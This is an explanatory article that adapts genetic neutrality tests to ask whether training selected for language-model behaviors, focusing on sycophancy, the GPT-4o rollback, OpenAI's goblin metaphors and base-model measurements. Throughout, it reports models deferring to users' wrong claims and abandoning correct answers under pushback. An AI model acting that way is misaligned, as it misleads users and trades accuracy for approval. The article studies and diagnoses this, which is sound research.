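# Neutral baselines for telling whether training selected for a model behavior

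## Ways a behavior can get into a trained model

A neutral baseline is the amount and pattern of change to expect in a model's behavior if training did not select for that behavior. The idea comes from population genetics, where researchers work out how gene frequencies would change without natural selection and compare that with the changes they observe. Developers of language models can use a neutral baseline when deciding how to correct an unwanted behavior. For example, if a company releases a model that is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users or pleases them at the expense of accuracy, the company has to decide which of several training stages to change, each with its own data and method.

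In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively suggests that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have together made the model sycophantic. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Rolling back an update removes the behavior without establishing its cause. It also discards any improvements in the update, so a developer who wants to keep them needs to know where the behavior came from.

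### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo 3 family of models together with its data and intermediate versions. Pretraining for these models used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, according to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues in *Olmo 3* (2025). Mid-training followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. The model that results from these stages is called the base model.

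A base model continues text. In an example from *Lecture 1* of Nathan Lambert's course on post-training, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It answers George W. Bush, then goes on to name the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. But base models don't learn only from web text. Ettinger and colleagues added instructions and worked reasoning to the mid-training data to prepare their model for later training.

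Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to probabilities over actions. For a language model the state is the prompt, the action is a complete response, and the policy is the model itself. The reward is a number that scores the response. In RLHF it comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which one they would prefer. Training then maximizes

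average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model).

The subtracted term is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model at the start of this stage. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the chosen response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The Olmo 3 assistant went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Commercial recipes are more complicated; Lambert describes leading models that go through many rounds of training, and recipes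 that train around ten specialist models and then merge their skills into one.

### Deference and capitulation

Sycophancy covers more than one behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in separating excessive flattery from agreement in which the model gives up a correct answer. Most of the evidence on the origins of sycophancy concerns agreement, which has two forms.

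Deference means moving toward a view or answer that the user states. For example, a user writes, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney. What is it?" and the model answers Sydney, although it answers Canberra when the user asks only the question. Capitulation means abandoning an answer after the user objects to it. The user asks for the capital, the model says Canberra, the user writes, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", and the model apologizes and switches to Sydney.

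Deference and capitulation may have different origins, though they look like the same weakness. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found deference in every base model they tested, while capitulation was largely absent from base models and present in every post-trained one. Other researchers give different accounts of where the two originate.

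### Five possible origins

A behavior is inherited if the model already had it before the training stage under study. For example, a chatbot can learn from its pretraining text to open a fairy tale with "Once upon a time", without anyone rewarding the phrase. A habit learned in SFT also counts as inherited when the stage under study is the reinforcement learning that came afterwards.

In direct selection, a behavior becomes more common because the behavior itself raises the reward. If users click thumbs-up more often on answers that agree with them, and training rewards thumbs-up, then training selects for agreement. OpenAI thought this probably contributed to the GPT-4o sycophancy episode.

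A behavior can also spread because it occurs together with something else that earns reward. This is indirect selection, which geneticists call hitchhiking. For example, from GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward encouraged playful language. Responses in that personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instruction as in samples with it, and OpenAI later found many creature words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5.

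Drift is change that comes from random sampling and has no preferred direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates it with a blindfolded person drawing colored balls from an urn. A large sample will have nearly the same mix of colors as the urn, but a small one may differ a good deal by chance. Training also involves many random draws, which determine the order of the examples and which responses the model tries. Two runs that differ only in their random seed might produce one model that tends to begin responses with "Certainly" and another that tends to begin with "Of course", and a third run could produce either tendency.

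Update bias also needs no preference in the reward, but the training algorithm gives it a direction. Growing length is a possible example. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote longer responses as training went on under GRPO, an algorithm that scores several responses to the same prompt against one another. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* points out that a reward for correctness is the same whether the solution takes 5 lines or 500. That explains why the reward didn't limit length, but not why length grew. The original form of GRPO does favor length, because it averages over the tokens of each response, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that an equally wrong answer of 100 tokens does. Some of the growth was probably still indirect selection, because longer reasoning also solves more problems.

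A better-documented bias favors small changes to the model. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) suggesting that when a model is trained by reinforcement learning on its own responses, it tends to reach the high-reward solutions to a new task that are closest to the original model. Inherited behaviors that don't affect the reward therefore have a good chance of surviving the training.

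### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Direct and indirect selection are hard to tell apart because in both cases the behavior correlates with higher reward. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the distinction for biology. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) writes that there is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, and selection *for* the trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

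Sober's illustration is a child's toy, described in a 1984 passage that the blog Hodges' Model (2017) reproduces. A closed cylinder contains balls and a series of discs with holes in them, one above another, with the largest holes at the top. Shaking it sends the smallest balls to the bottom and leaves larger ones on the levels above. Balls of the same size have the same color, so all the black ones end up at the bottom and the pink ones just above them. The toy has selected black balls, but it has selected for small size. A small green ball would also have fallen to the bottom, and a large black one would have stayed up. The sorted balls alone can't reveal this, because every ball of a given size has the same color. To find out, one has to know how the toy works or add a ball that breaks the pattern.

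The goblin case raises the same difficulty. OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and the Nerdy reward scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is good evidence of selection of goblin talk, but it does not show whether the reward responded to the creatures or to the playfulness around them. OpenAI's account describes it both ways. One could test this by replacing the goblin in a playful response with something equally playful and scoring the response again.

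Selection can also act on a trait without changing how common it is. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, discusses an experiment by Candolin (2004) on the water boatman, an aquatic insect whose males compete for mates. Large bodies helped males to mate, while large claw-like segments on the forelegs hindered them. Because larger males also tended to have larger segments, the two effects cancelled, and segment size had no net relation to mating success. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o episode in a similar way, saying that the update weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If this is right, a steady rate of sycophancy before the update would not have proved that the rewards had no effect on it.

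These questions are easy to skip because stories about selection are easy to tell. For example, people like to hear that they are right, so one might conclude that sycophancy comes from human raters. *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) criticized similar reasoning in evolutionary biology, where, in their view, the "adaptationist programme" divided an organism into separate traits and proposed an adaptive story for each. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that carry the domes of St Mark's in Venice. Mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might suppose the builders wanted triangles there, but anyone who mounts a dome on rounded arches gets them. A trait's present usefulness is therefore weak evidence about its origin. The story about raters may well be true of capitulation, but it cannot explain the deference that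 Yao and colleagues measured in base models, which had not yet been through preference training.

### What to change, and how much each origin contributed

The remedy depends on the behavior's origin. If the behavior was inherited, developers can look for its source in the pretraining or mid-training data, although later training can also counteract it. If it was directly selected, they need different preference data or a corrected reward model. If it was indirectly selected, they can drop the reward term that reinforces it, or add examples that have the rewarded trait or the behavior but not both. In the goblin case, OpenAI dropped the reward term and also filtered creature words out of the training data. Drift doesn't come from any particular training ingredient, so another run may be enough. An update bias requires a change to the training algorithm.

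Blank and colleagues measured capitulation in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant and found that it rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. They found no overt examples of capitulation in the preference data, and filtering out as many as 60,000 pairs had little effect. Changing the source of the responses had a much larger effect. In part of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every chosen response, and a small and far less sycophantic one, Qwen3-0.6B, had written every rejected response. Training on that part alone produced a capitulation rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%. An update bias that acts regardless of the data would not have reversed in this way. The training method also mattered, since SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase.

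So one behavior can have several origins at once, and in a simplified case the arithmetic is easy to follow. Under a KL penalty, as Lambert shows, the best possible policy takes each response's probability in the reference model, multiplies it by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that all agreeing responses earn one reward and all other responses another, and call the difference the reward gap. Then

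log-odds of agreement after training = log-odds before training + reward gap/β,

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of not agreeing. A reward gap equal to β would raise a rate of 10% to 23% and a rate of 40% to 64%, but a rate of 1% only to about 3%. The same reward thus has very different effects on models that start from different places.

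On the right-hand side, the log-odds before training are the inherited part, and the reward gap represents selection, without separating direct from indirect selection. Drift and update bias do not appear because the formula describes the ideal end point of training, and they are ways a real run can miss it. Real runs usually stop short of that point, and some 2026 recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty to a reference model. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, but it shows that it is more useful to ask how much pretraining and reward each contributed to a model's sycophancy than to ask which one caused it.

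## Neutrality tests in genetics and how they carry over to training

Measuring how much a reward contributed to a behavior requires knowing how much the behavior would have changed without it. Population geneticists have worked on the equivalent question since the 1960s, when new laboratory methods let them measure genetic variation directly and they found far more than they had expected.

### Neutral theory

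Biologists had assumed that natural selection acted strongly on most variants of a protein, leaving each gene with one standard version and a few rare, harmful ones. In 1966 Lewontin and Hubby estimated that a quarter to a third of the genes in one fruit fly species came in more than one version, according to Stanford University's *Natural Selection III. Genome-wide extent of selection* (2023).

Two years later, in *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, Motoo Kimura proposed that much of the change in DNA makes no difference to survival. He used comparisons of hemoglobin across mammals to estimate how often one DNA letter replaces another throughout a species. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had put the limit for selection at roughly one replacement every 300 generations, because carriers of the old version must die or leave fewer offspring for each replacement to happen. Kimura's rate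 was much higher. As Dietrich and Aronson explain, he concluded that mammals could not sustain such losses unless most of the replacements were neutral, meaning neither helpful nor harmful.

Selection still has a large role in neutral theory. Kimura held that selection removes many harmful mutations, and that helpful ones are too rare to explain much of the change in DNA. He did not dispute that adaptation explains visible traits such as camouflage. The theory's most lasting use has been as a default assumption. In Quanta Magazine's *How Neutral Theory Altered Ideas About Biodiversity*, the biologist Armand Leroi says that anyone who thinks selection favored a variant must first show that neutrality can't explain it.

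### How sampling alone changes a frequency

The standard model of drift is the Wright–Fisher model, named after Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher. It describes a population of constant size N, in which each organism has two copies of a gene and every generation completely replaces the one before. Each of the 2N new copies descends from an old copy picked at random, so one old copy can have several descendants and another none. According to *Notes on population genetics and evolution*, by Mirny, Berwick and colleagues, the model's other assumptions include random mating, no mutation and no selection.

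If ten organisms carry 20 copies of a gene between them, 10 of them version A, the number of A copies in the next generation varies like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. It is exactly 10 only 18% of the time, and its standard deviation is 2.2 copies, or 11 percentage points. If it comes out at 12, nothing pulls the frequency back to 50%, because the next draw is from a population that is now 60% A. The count might go on to 11, 14, 17 and eventually 20, when the other version is gone and A is fixed. Starting from 10 copies, the count is equally likely to end at 0.

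For a version with frequency p, the standard deviation of the change in one generation is

√(p(1 − p) / 2N).

With 2,000 copies instead of 20, the standard deviation at 50% would be about 1 point instead of 11.

The model also gives the chance of fixation. Every copy alive now is equally likely to be the one from which all later copies descend, so a neutral version becomes fixed with a probability equal to its present frequency. A new mutation starts as one copy in 2N. If each copy mutates at a rate μ per generation, the population produces 2Nμ new mutations, and the rate at which neutral mutations become fixed is

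2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ.

The population size cancels out, leaving a definite prediction of what happens without selection. This prediction offers a simple explanation for why many proteins have changed at a fairly steady rate over hundreds of millions of years, even as populations grew and shrank.

### From a prediction to a test

A neutrality test shows whether the data differ from the neutral prediction by more than chance allows. A simple version relies on redundancy in the genetic code. Three DNA letters specify one amino acid, a building block of proteins, but several triplets can specify the same one. Changing CCC to CCG still gives proline, so the change is silent, while changing CCC to GCC gives alanine. If neither kind of change affected survival, both would accumulate at the same rate per available site.

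Amino-acid changes usually accumulate more slowly than silent ones because many of them are harmful. Stanford University reports that the ratio of amino-acid to silent changes per site averages about 0.14 for human genes. A ratio well above 1 suggests that selection favored the amino-acid changes. In 1988 Hughes and Nei found such ratios in immune-system genes whose proteins display fragments of other proteins, including those of pathogens. In the part of one protein that binds the fragments, the per-site figures on their scale were 13.3 for amino-acid changes and 3.5 for silent ones. In nearby parts that don't touch the fragments, the figures were 1.6 and 2.5.

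This ratio misses much of the selection that occurs. Suppose that 20% of the possible amino-acid changes in a gene are neutral, 1% give an advantage of 0.1%, and the rest are too harmful to spread. In a population of 10,000, selection would account for half of the amino-acid changes that became fixed, yet the ratio would be only 0.4.

### The McDonald–Kreitman test

McDonald and Kreitman (1991), in *Adaptive Protein Evolution at the Adh Locus in Drosophila*, proposed a more sensitive comparison. They sequenced Adh, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, in several individuals from each of three fruit fly species. They classified each DNA difference as either fixed between species or polymorphic (varying within a species), and noted whether it changed an amino acid or was silent.

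| | Fixed between species | Polymorphic within a species |
|---|---|---|
| Amino-acid changes | 7 | 2 |
| Silent changes | 17 | 42 |
| Amino-acid changes as a share of the column | 29% | 5% |

Without selection for new amino acids, the two columns should have the same proportions. Changes harmful enough to disappear almost at once don't affect this. If only a tenth of possible amino-acid changes are neutral, for example, the amino-acid counts in both columns fall by the same factor. Helpful changes make the proportions differ. They spread so quickly that a sample of living flies rarely includes one that is not yet fixed, but once fixed they remain as differences between species. *Adaptive Protein Evolution in Animals and the Effective Population Size Hypothesis* explains that they therefore add noticeably to the fixed differences and hardly at all to the polymorphisms.

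With 2 amino-acid changes for every 42 silent ones among the polymorphisms, one would expect 17 × 2/42, or 0.8, amino-acid changes to go with the 17 silent fixed differences. McDonald and Kreitman found 7. The share of fixed amino-acid changes that the test attributes to selection, usually written α, is

α = 1 − (17 × 2)/(7 × 42) = 0.88.

*Inferring selection in the Anopheles gambiae species complex* gives this formula and its assumptions that silent changes and nearly all amino-acid polymorphisms are effectively neutral.

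The original p-value of 0.006 came from a G-test, an approximate method that works poorly with small counts. *Fisher's exact test of independence*, in McDonald's Handbook of Biological Statistics, gives an exact p-value of 0.0067 for a table with 43 silent polymorphisms. Stanford University and a Macmillan textbook both list 42, for which the exact test gives 0.0073. The discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, but α is less secure than the p-value because it depends on only two polymorphic amino-acid changes. If there had been four, α would have been 0.77.

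Silent sites make a good control because they lie among the amino-acid sites, in the same gene of the same flies. The population's history, the mutation rate and the time since the species separated therefore affect both kinds of site. Holsinger (2023) points out in *Detecting selection on nucleotide polymorphisms* that the comparison works even when researchers don't know any of these.

The test does not show what selection favored. Textbooks long explained the evolution of Adh in one of these species, *Drosophila melanogaster*, as an adaptation to alcohol-rich surroundings. In an experiment reported in a 2017 University of Oregon paper on testing adaptation using ancestral reconstruction, researchers put reconstructed ancestral versions of the gene into living flies, and the results clearly refuted that explanation for the changes in the enzyme. The counts in the table have not changed,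 but they need another explanation. Similarly, if a test showed that training had selected for something connected with sycophancy, it would not follow that the reward favored agreement itself.

### Control behaviors in place of silent sites

Researchers have used neutral baselines outside genetics. For example, short words tend to have more meanings than long ones, which might suggest that speakers prefer to reuse words that are easy to say. Trott's *Are Neutral Models Useful?* describes a test of this idea by Trott and Bergen (2020), who randomly generated artificial vocabularies from the sound patterns of real languages. Short words in these vocabularies also had several meanings by chance alone, and more than real short words have. So if there is any pressure on real vocabularies, it may work against words with several meanings.

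Language models have no exact equivalent of silent sites. The genetic code guarantees that a silent change leaves the protein the same, but any difference between two responses could change the reward, because a reward model scores the whole text. The best available substitute is a set of control behaviors that there is reason to believe do not affect the reward. Examples might be writing "for instance" where "for example" would also work, or which of two equally good methods an answer describes first.

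Geneticists can look for selection by scanning a genome for outliers. Drift makes the frequency of each variant differ between separate populations, and if all variants are neutral, these differences should be about the same size, apart from chance. Holsinger describes a scan of human chromosome 7 in which some variants differed between populations far more than chance would explain, which makes them candidates for selection.

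The following rank test adapts this idea to behaviors. It is not an established method, and the numbers are invented. A laboratory trains a model several times from the same checkpoint, changing only the random seed. Sycophancy rises by an average of 12 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, which gives a ratio of 6. Drift explains this poorly, because it would have lowered sycophancy in some runs. But an update bias or a general change in the model's style could have raised it in every run. The laboratory therefore measures 20 control behaviors in the same runs and calculates the same ratio for each, ignoring whether the behavior rose or fell.

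Suppose the largest ratio among the controls is 4.1. If sycophancy were just another neutral behavior, each of the 21 behaviors would be equally likely to have the largest ratio, so the chance of its being sycophancy would be 1/21, or 0.048. In general,

p-value = (1 + number of controls with a ratio at least as large) / (1 + number of controls).

Suppose instead that the controls have ratios from 5 to 8, with 11 of them at 6 or above. The p-value is then 12/21, or 0.57. Sycophancy has risen by the same 12 points, with the same variation between seeds, but a change of that size is ordinary in this training.

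The ratios also give a rough estimate of how much selection contributed. If a typical control has a ratio of 2, sycophancy might have moved about 4 points in either direction without selection. Selection would then have contributed about 8 to 16 points, though the ratios don't measure how much of that was direct.

A high p-value does not prove that the reward was neutral toward sycophancy. Quanta Magazine reports that Leroi and colleagues call the habit of rejecting selection merely because neutrality could also explain a pattern "neutral syndrome". In the second version of the example, the reward might have produced 5 of the 12 points without the test detecting it. The number of controls also limits how low the p-value can go. With 20 controls it can't fall below 1/21, and reaching 0.01 takes 99 controls.

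### Choosing the controls

The calculation assumes that the controls resemble sycophancy in everything except the reward. They should therefore be about as common as sycophancy before training. In the population of 20 gene copies, the standard deviation per generation is 11 points for a version at 50% but only 5 points for a version at 5%. A model behavior that starts near 0% or 100% likewise has little room to move in one direction. The controls should also include choices about content, such as which reading of an ambiguous question the model answers, since punctuation may shift more easily than opinions do. They should be varied too, because twenty formatting habits that rise and fall together provide little more information than one.

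It is best to choose the controls before looking at the results, because afterwards it is tempting to find reasons to drop the ones that moved most.

The most serious danger is a control that the reward favors without the laboratory knowing. Mentions of goblins would have looked like an excellent control before OpenAI traced the goblins in its models' metaphors to the Nerdy personality. They were trivial and easy to count, and it would have been hard to imagine a reward that favored them. Suppose the reward also favored two of the 20 controls in the first version of the example, and their ratios were 7 and 9. The p-value would rise from 1/21 to 3/21, or 0.14, and the laboratory might miss real selection for sycophancy.

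The opposite mistake is also possible. If the reward penalizes any departure from standard spelling, spelling will change less than a neutral behavior would. A baseline made of such controls is too narrow, so ordinary changes will look like selection. Geneticists face a similar problem. Holsinger notes that selection may sometimes act on which of several equivalent triplets a gene uses. A laboratory can reduce the risk by scoring pairs of responses that differ only in the control behavior and removing any control that clearly affects the score.

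### Training on a model's own output

There is one kind of training in which the connection with drift is exact, at least in a simplified case. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, considers a model that learns only from its parent's output. The parent has a set of items, which could be facts or ways of behaving, each with some probability. One draws n samples from the parent and gives the child the frequencies observed in the sample. This is the Wright–Fisher model, with n samples in place of 2N gene copies. If H is the probability that two randomly drawn items differ, then after t generations its expected value is

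H at the start × (1 − 1/n)^t.

Rare items tend to disappear first. An item with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and if it is absent, a child model that copies the sample exactly will never produce it. So an inherited behavior can disappear even if nothing selected against it. Adding real data to each generation works like immigration. Gilestro calculates that ten real samples per generation preserve about 95% of the original diversity, no matter how many model-generated samples are used with them.

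Gilestro credits earlier researchers with comparing drift to model collapse, the loss of variety in models that learn from other models' output. Newer measurements show how far real networks depart from pure drift. Two sequence-generating networks assigned some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than they would under pure drift. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster. It began with 30 kinds of handwritten digit and produced only one after 15 generations of training on its own images. Adding a single parameter to the Wright–Fisher model reproduced both kinds of departure.

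This concentration on common outputs matters for a neutral baseline because it can make a common behavior more common without any reward. Suppose a model agrees with its users 60% of the time, and each round of training on its own output multiplies the log-odds of agreement by 1.25. The rate is 62% after one round and 98% after ten. Someone who assumed that neutral training would leave the rate unchanged would wrongly conclude that something had rewarded agreement.

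Gilestro did not study preference training. In post-training, the nearest equivalent to neutral sampling is SFT on unfiltered model-written responses. The sampling is no longer neutral once developers keep only the better responses or reinforcement learning gives them more weight.

### Where the analogy fails

Selection carries over well from genetics to training. In the simplest genetic model, each variant's new frequency is its old frequency times its fitness, rescaled so that the frequencies sum to one. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with exp(reward/β) in place of fitness. Most of the difficulty is in working out what would happen without selection.

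One difficulty is that all of a model's behaviors depend on the same weights. In sexual reproduction, recombination shuffles the versions of different genes, so selection on one site has little effect on sites far away. Holsinger describes an analysis of Adh in which extra variation, probably caused by selection, extended only 200 to 300 DNA letters on either side of one site. No comparable distance is known for a model's behaviors. A reward for playfulness spread the goblins, and a control behavior that isn't rewarded directly may also change because of a reward for something else.

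A model is thus more like a stretch of genome with very little recombination. Begun and Aquadro found in 1992 that such stretches in fruit flies have unusually low diversity, which they attributed to neutral variants hitchhiking with favored ones nearby. In the rank test, the controls therefore show how far behaviors move as side effects of the rest of training. If sycophancy moves further than the controls, the shift is probably not an ordinary side effect, but it could still be an unusually strong one.

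Another difficulty is that a training run is a single lineage, whereas geneticists can compare many individuals and thousands of genes that evolved partly independently. A laboratory that samples 10,000 responses from its final model can estimate that model's behavior rate very precisely, but it has still seen only one outcome of training. Measuring how much a second run would have differed requires more runs, which are expensive for large models.

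Updates to a model also have a direction. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and selection acts on them afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses the rewards to calculate which way to move the weights, and it changes many of them at once. Without neutral changes arriving at a known rate μ, researchers can't derive a baseline and have to estimate one from control behaviors, repeated runs or training on random rewards.

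Under drift alone, changes in gene frequency are uncorrelated from one generation to the next, so geneticists can take correlated changes as evidence of selection. According to Holsinger, Buffalo and Coop used such correlations to attribute between 17% and 37% of the frequency changes in a ten-generation laboratory experiment to selection. In training, correlation alone is not evidence of selection. Most optimizers for language models use momentum, which blends each new gradient with earlier ones, so consecutive changes can correlate even if the reward is random. The same caution applies to the frequency increment test, a genetic method for series of measurements over time.

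### False signals of selection

Researchers have repeatedly mistaken other processes for selection even in genetics, where the baseline has a firmer foundation. Changes in population size are a common cause of this mistake. In 1947 Fisher and E. B. Ford argued that gene frequencies in a population of scarlet tiger moths fluctuated too much to be explained by drift, so selection must be at work. Wright replied that they had no population counts for the years with the significant fluctuations. The population might have shrunk in those years, which would have made drift stronger (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He also objected that disproving drift does not prove selection.

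Tests based on DNA have the same weakness. Tajima's D compares two estimates of genetic diversity that should agree under neutrality. A population crash shifts it in the same direction as selection that maintains two versions of a gene. Welch (2006), in *Estimating the genomewide rate of adaptive protein evolution in Drosophila*, warns that a high McDonald–Kreitman estimate of the share of amino-acid changes due to selection may reflect changes in population size. While a population is small, drift can fix slightly harmful amino-acid changes. If the population later grows, selection keeps new changes of this kind rare, and the fixed ones look like an excess of helpful changes.

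In training, the counterpart of population size is the amount of random variation in each update, which depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the number of responses sampled per prompt. A laboratory might measure the variation between seeds in a stage with large batches, then apply that figure to a stage with batches a quarter of the size. If sampling works as it does in the Wright–Fisher model, the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, and a ratio of 6 should be 3. Measuring the variation in the stage under study, with the same settings, avoids this error. Control behaviors from that stage also help, for the same reason that Holsinger gives for comparing many genes, which is that all the genes have been through the same changes in population size.

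Biased gene conversion can also be mistaken for selection. When paired chromosomes exchange material, the cell repairs mismatches between them, and in many species the repair tends to favor the DNA letters G and C over A and T. Those letters can then spread without benefiting the organism. The counterpart in training is an update bias, such as the original GRPO's tendency to lengthen wrong answers. Controls reveal an update bias only if it affects them too. For example, if longer answers give a model more opportunities to flatter the user, flattery could rise with length, and comparing it with controls unrelated to length would make the rise look like selection.

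The best-known recent case concerns human height. Several studies had found that genetic variants associated with greater height were more common in northern Europe than in southern Europe, by more than drift would explain. In 2019, Berg et al. and Sohail et al. repeated the analysis using the UK Biobank, a large and more uniform sample of people in Britain, and the evidence of selection mostly disappeared. The earlier estimates had combined data from people of different ancestries without fully correcting for the differences. The resulting errors were tiny for each variant but tended to go in the same direction, so they became substantial when researchers added up the effects of many variants.

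Comparisons between many language models carry a similar risk, because models from one developer often share pretraining data, example responses and reward models. Gilestro found an example while trying to predict how badly a model would perform if it was made by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models. At first the best predictor was the similarity between the two models' weight changes, with a correlation of 0.60. But the similar pairs had also trained on the same prompts, with conflicting instructions about how to answer them. When Gilestro added pairs that shared prompts without conflicting instructions, the correlation fell to 0.03. If models with more preference training are more sycophantic, it is therefore worth checking whether they also come from the same few families. Comparing successive checkpoints of a single model avoids most of this problem.

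## Measuring the behavior so that base and trained models can be compared

Measuring how post-training changed a behavior requires the behavior's rate before and after post-training. The earlier rate has to come from a base model, which continues text rather than responding as a chat assistant. If the base model agrees with users less often than the assistant built from it, post-training may have made the model more sycophantic, or the base model may not have treated the text as a question to answer.

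### An early dispute about base models

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic's models at several sizes and after different amounts of RLHF. Each prompt began with a short biography of a user who stated an opinion, for example that recent research on text generation had made remarkable progress. The model then had to choose between two lettered answers to whether it agreed with a claim on the same subject. Larger models took the user's side more often. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with none were about as sycophantic as those with many steps. Perez and colleagues thought this worrying but perhaps to be expected, since internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views.

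The blogger nostalgebraist found the result startling, because the prompt gives a base model no evidence that this "Assistant" will agree with this "Human". In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's models. The base model davinci sided with the user 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%, where 50% would mean no preference. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. Leo Gao of OpenAI reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, had sided with the user more than 90% of the time in an earlier run.

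Readers of the post proposed several explanations for the disagreement, including the choice of statistic. nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, while Perez and colleagues had counted the questions on which that answer was the more probable one. A model that gave the agreeing answer a 55% probability on every question would score 55% by averaging and 100% by counting. But the results hardly changed when nostalgebraist used the counting method. Ending the prompt with "I believe the best answer is", as in the original test, also made little difference.

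Another reader suspected that the model with zero RLHF steps was not a base model, because an earlier Anthropic recipe had started with context distillation. This method trains a model to behave as if its prompt contained example conversations. The earlier recipe used 14 conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, from which a model could learn to agree. Perez replied that the paper had not used context distillation. The two companies' base models therefore seem to have differed, perhaps because of their pretraining text, but the discussion did not establish why.

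*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models. It found that the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM-8B repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than its base model, and that sycophancy also increased with model size.

### Gap, push and flip

Part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. A model changes its answer when the influence of the user's claim outweighs the model's preference for its original answer, so a low rate of change can mean either that the claim had little influence or that the preference was strong.

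Yao and colleagues measured the two separately in 13 checkpoints, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Tülu 3, a public post-training recipe that starts from the Llama 3.1 base. They asked each multiple-choice question once on its own and once after a sentence such as "I think the answer is B." Both prompts ended with "Answer:", and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each option letter as the next token. A base model can do this task because it only has to continue the text by one letter.

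Let *a* be the model's answer to the question on its own and *x* the option that the claim names. Then

gap = log p(*a*) − log p(*x*)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim.

Both are in logits, the unit of log-odds. The gap without the claim is the model's firmness on that question. A flip occurs when *x* becomes the model's answer, which requires

push ≥ gap without the claim.

Suppose a question offers only Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. A base model gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 30%, so the gap between their logits is log(70/30), or 0.85. The assistant trained from it gives them 98% and 2%, a gap of 3.89. The user then says the answer is Sydney, which lowers the gap by 2 in both models. The base model's gap falls to −1.15, so it now gives Sydney 76% and changes its answer. The assistant's gap falls to 1.89, so it still gives Canberra 87%. A tester who counted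 only changed answers would conclude that training had made the model resistant to the user, though the claim shifted both models equally. Even if training had made the claim lower the assistant's gap by 3.5, the assistant would still have answered Canberra.

The remedy is to compare models on questions where they have the same gap. Yao and colleagues took the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, sorted them by gap and divided them into five groups of equal size. They then plotted each group's push and flip rate against its median gap. This puts all the checkpoints on one scale, so one can compare a base model and its assistant at, say, a gap of 3 logits. However, the two models will usually reach that gap on different questions, perhaps some of the easiest in the set for the base model and some of the hardest for the assistant.

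The adjustment matters because post-training made every lineage much firmer. It multiplied the gap between a model's answer and the runner-up by two to twenty, depending on the lineage and the dataset, while accuracy rose by only a few points on three of the four datasets. Size had much less effect, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model was less firm than the 8-billion-parameter assistant. Within a checkpoint, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between the loosest and firmest groups, so the flip rate depended mostly on the gap.

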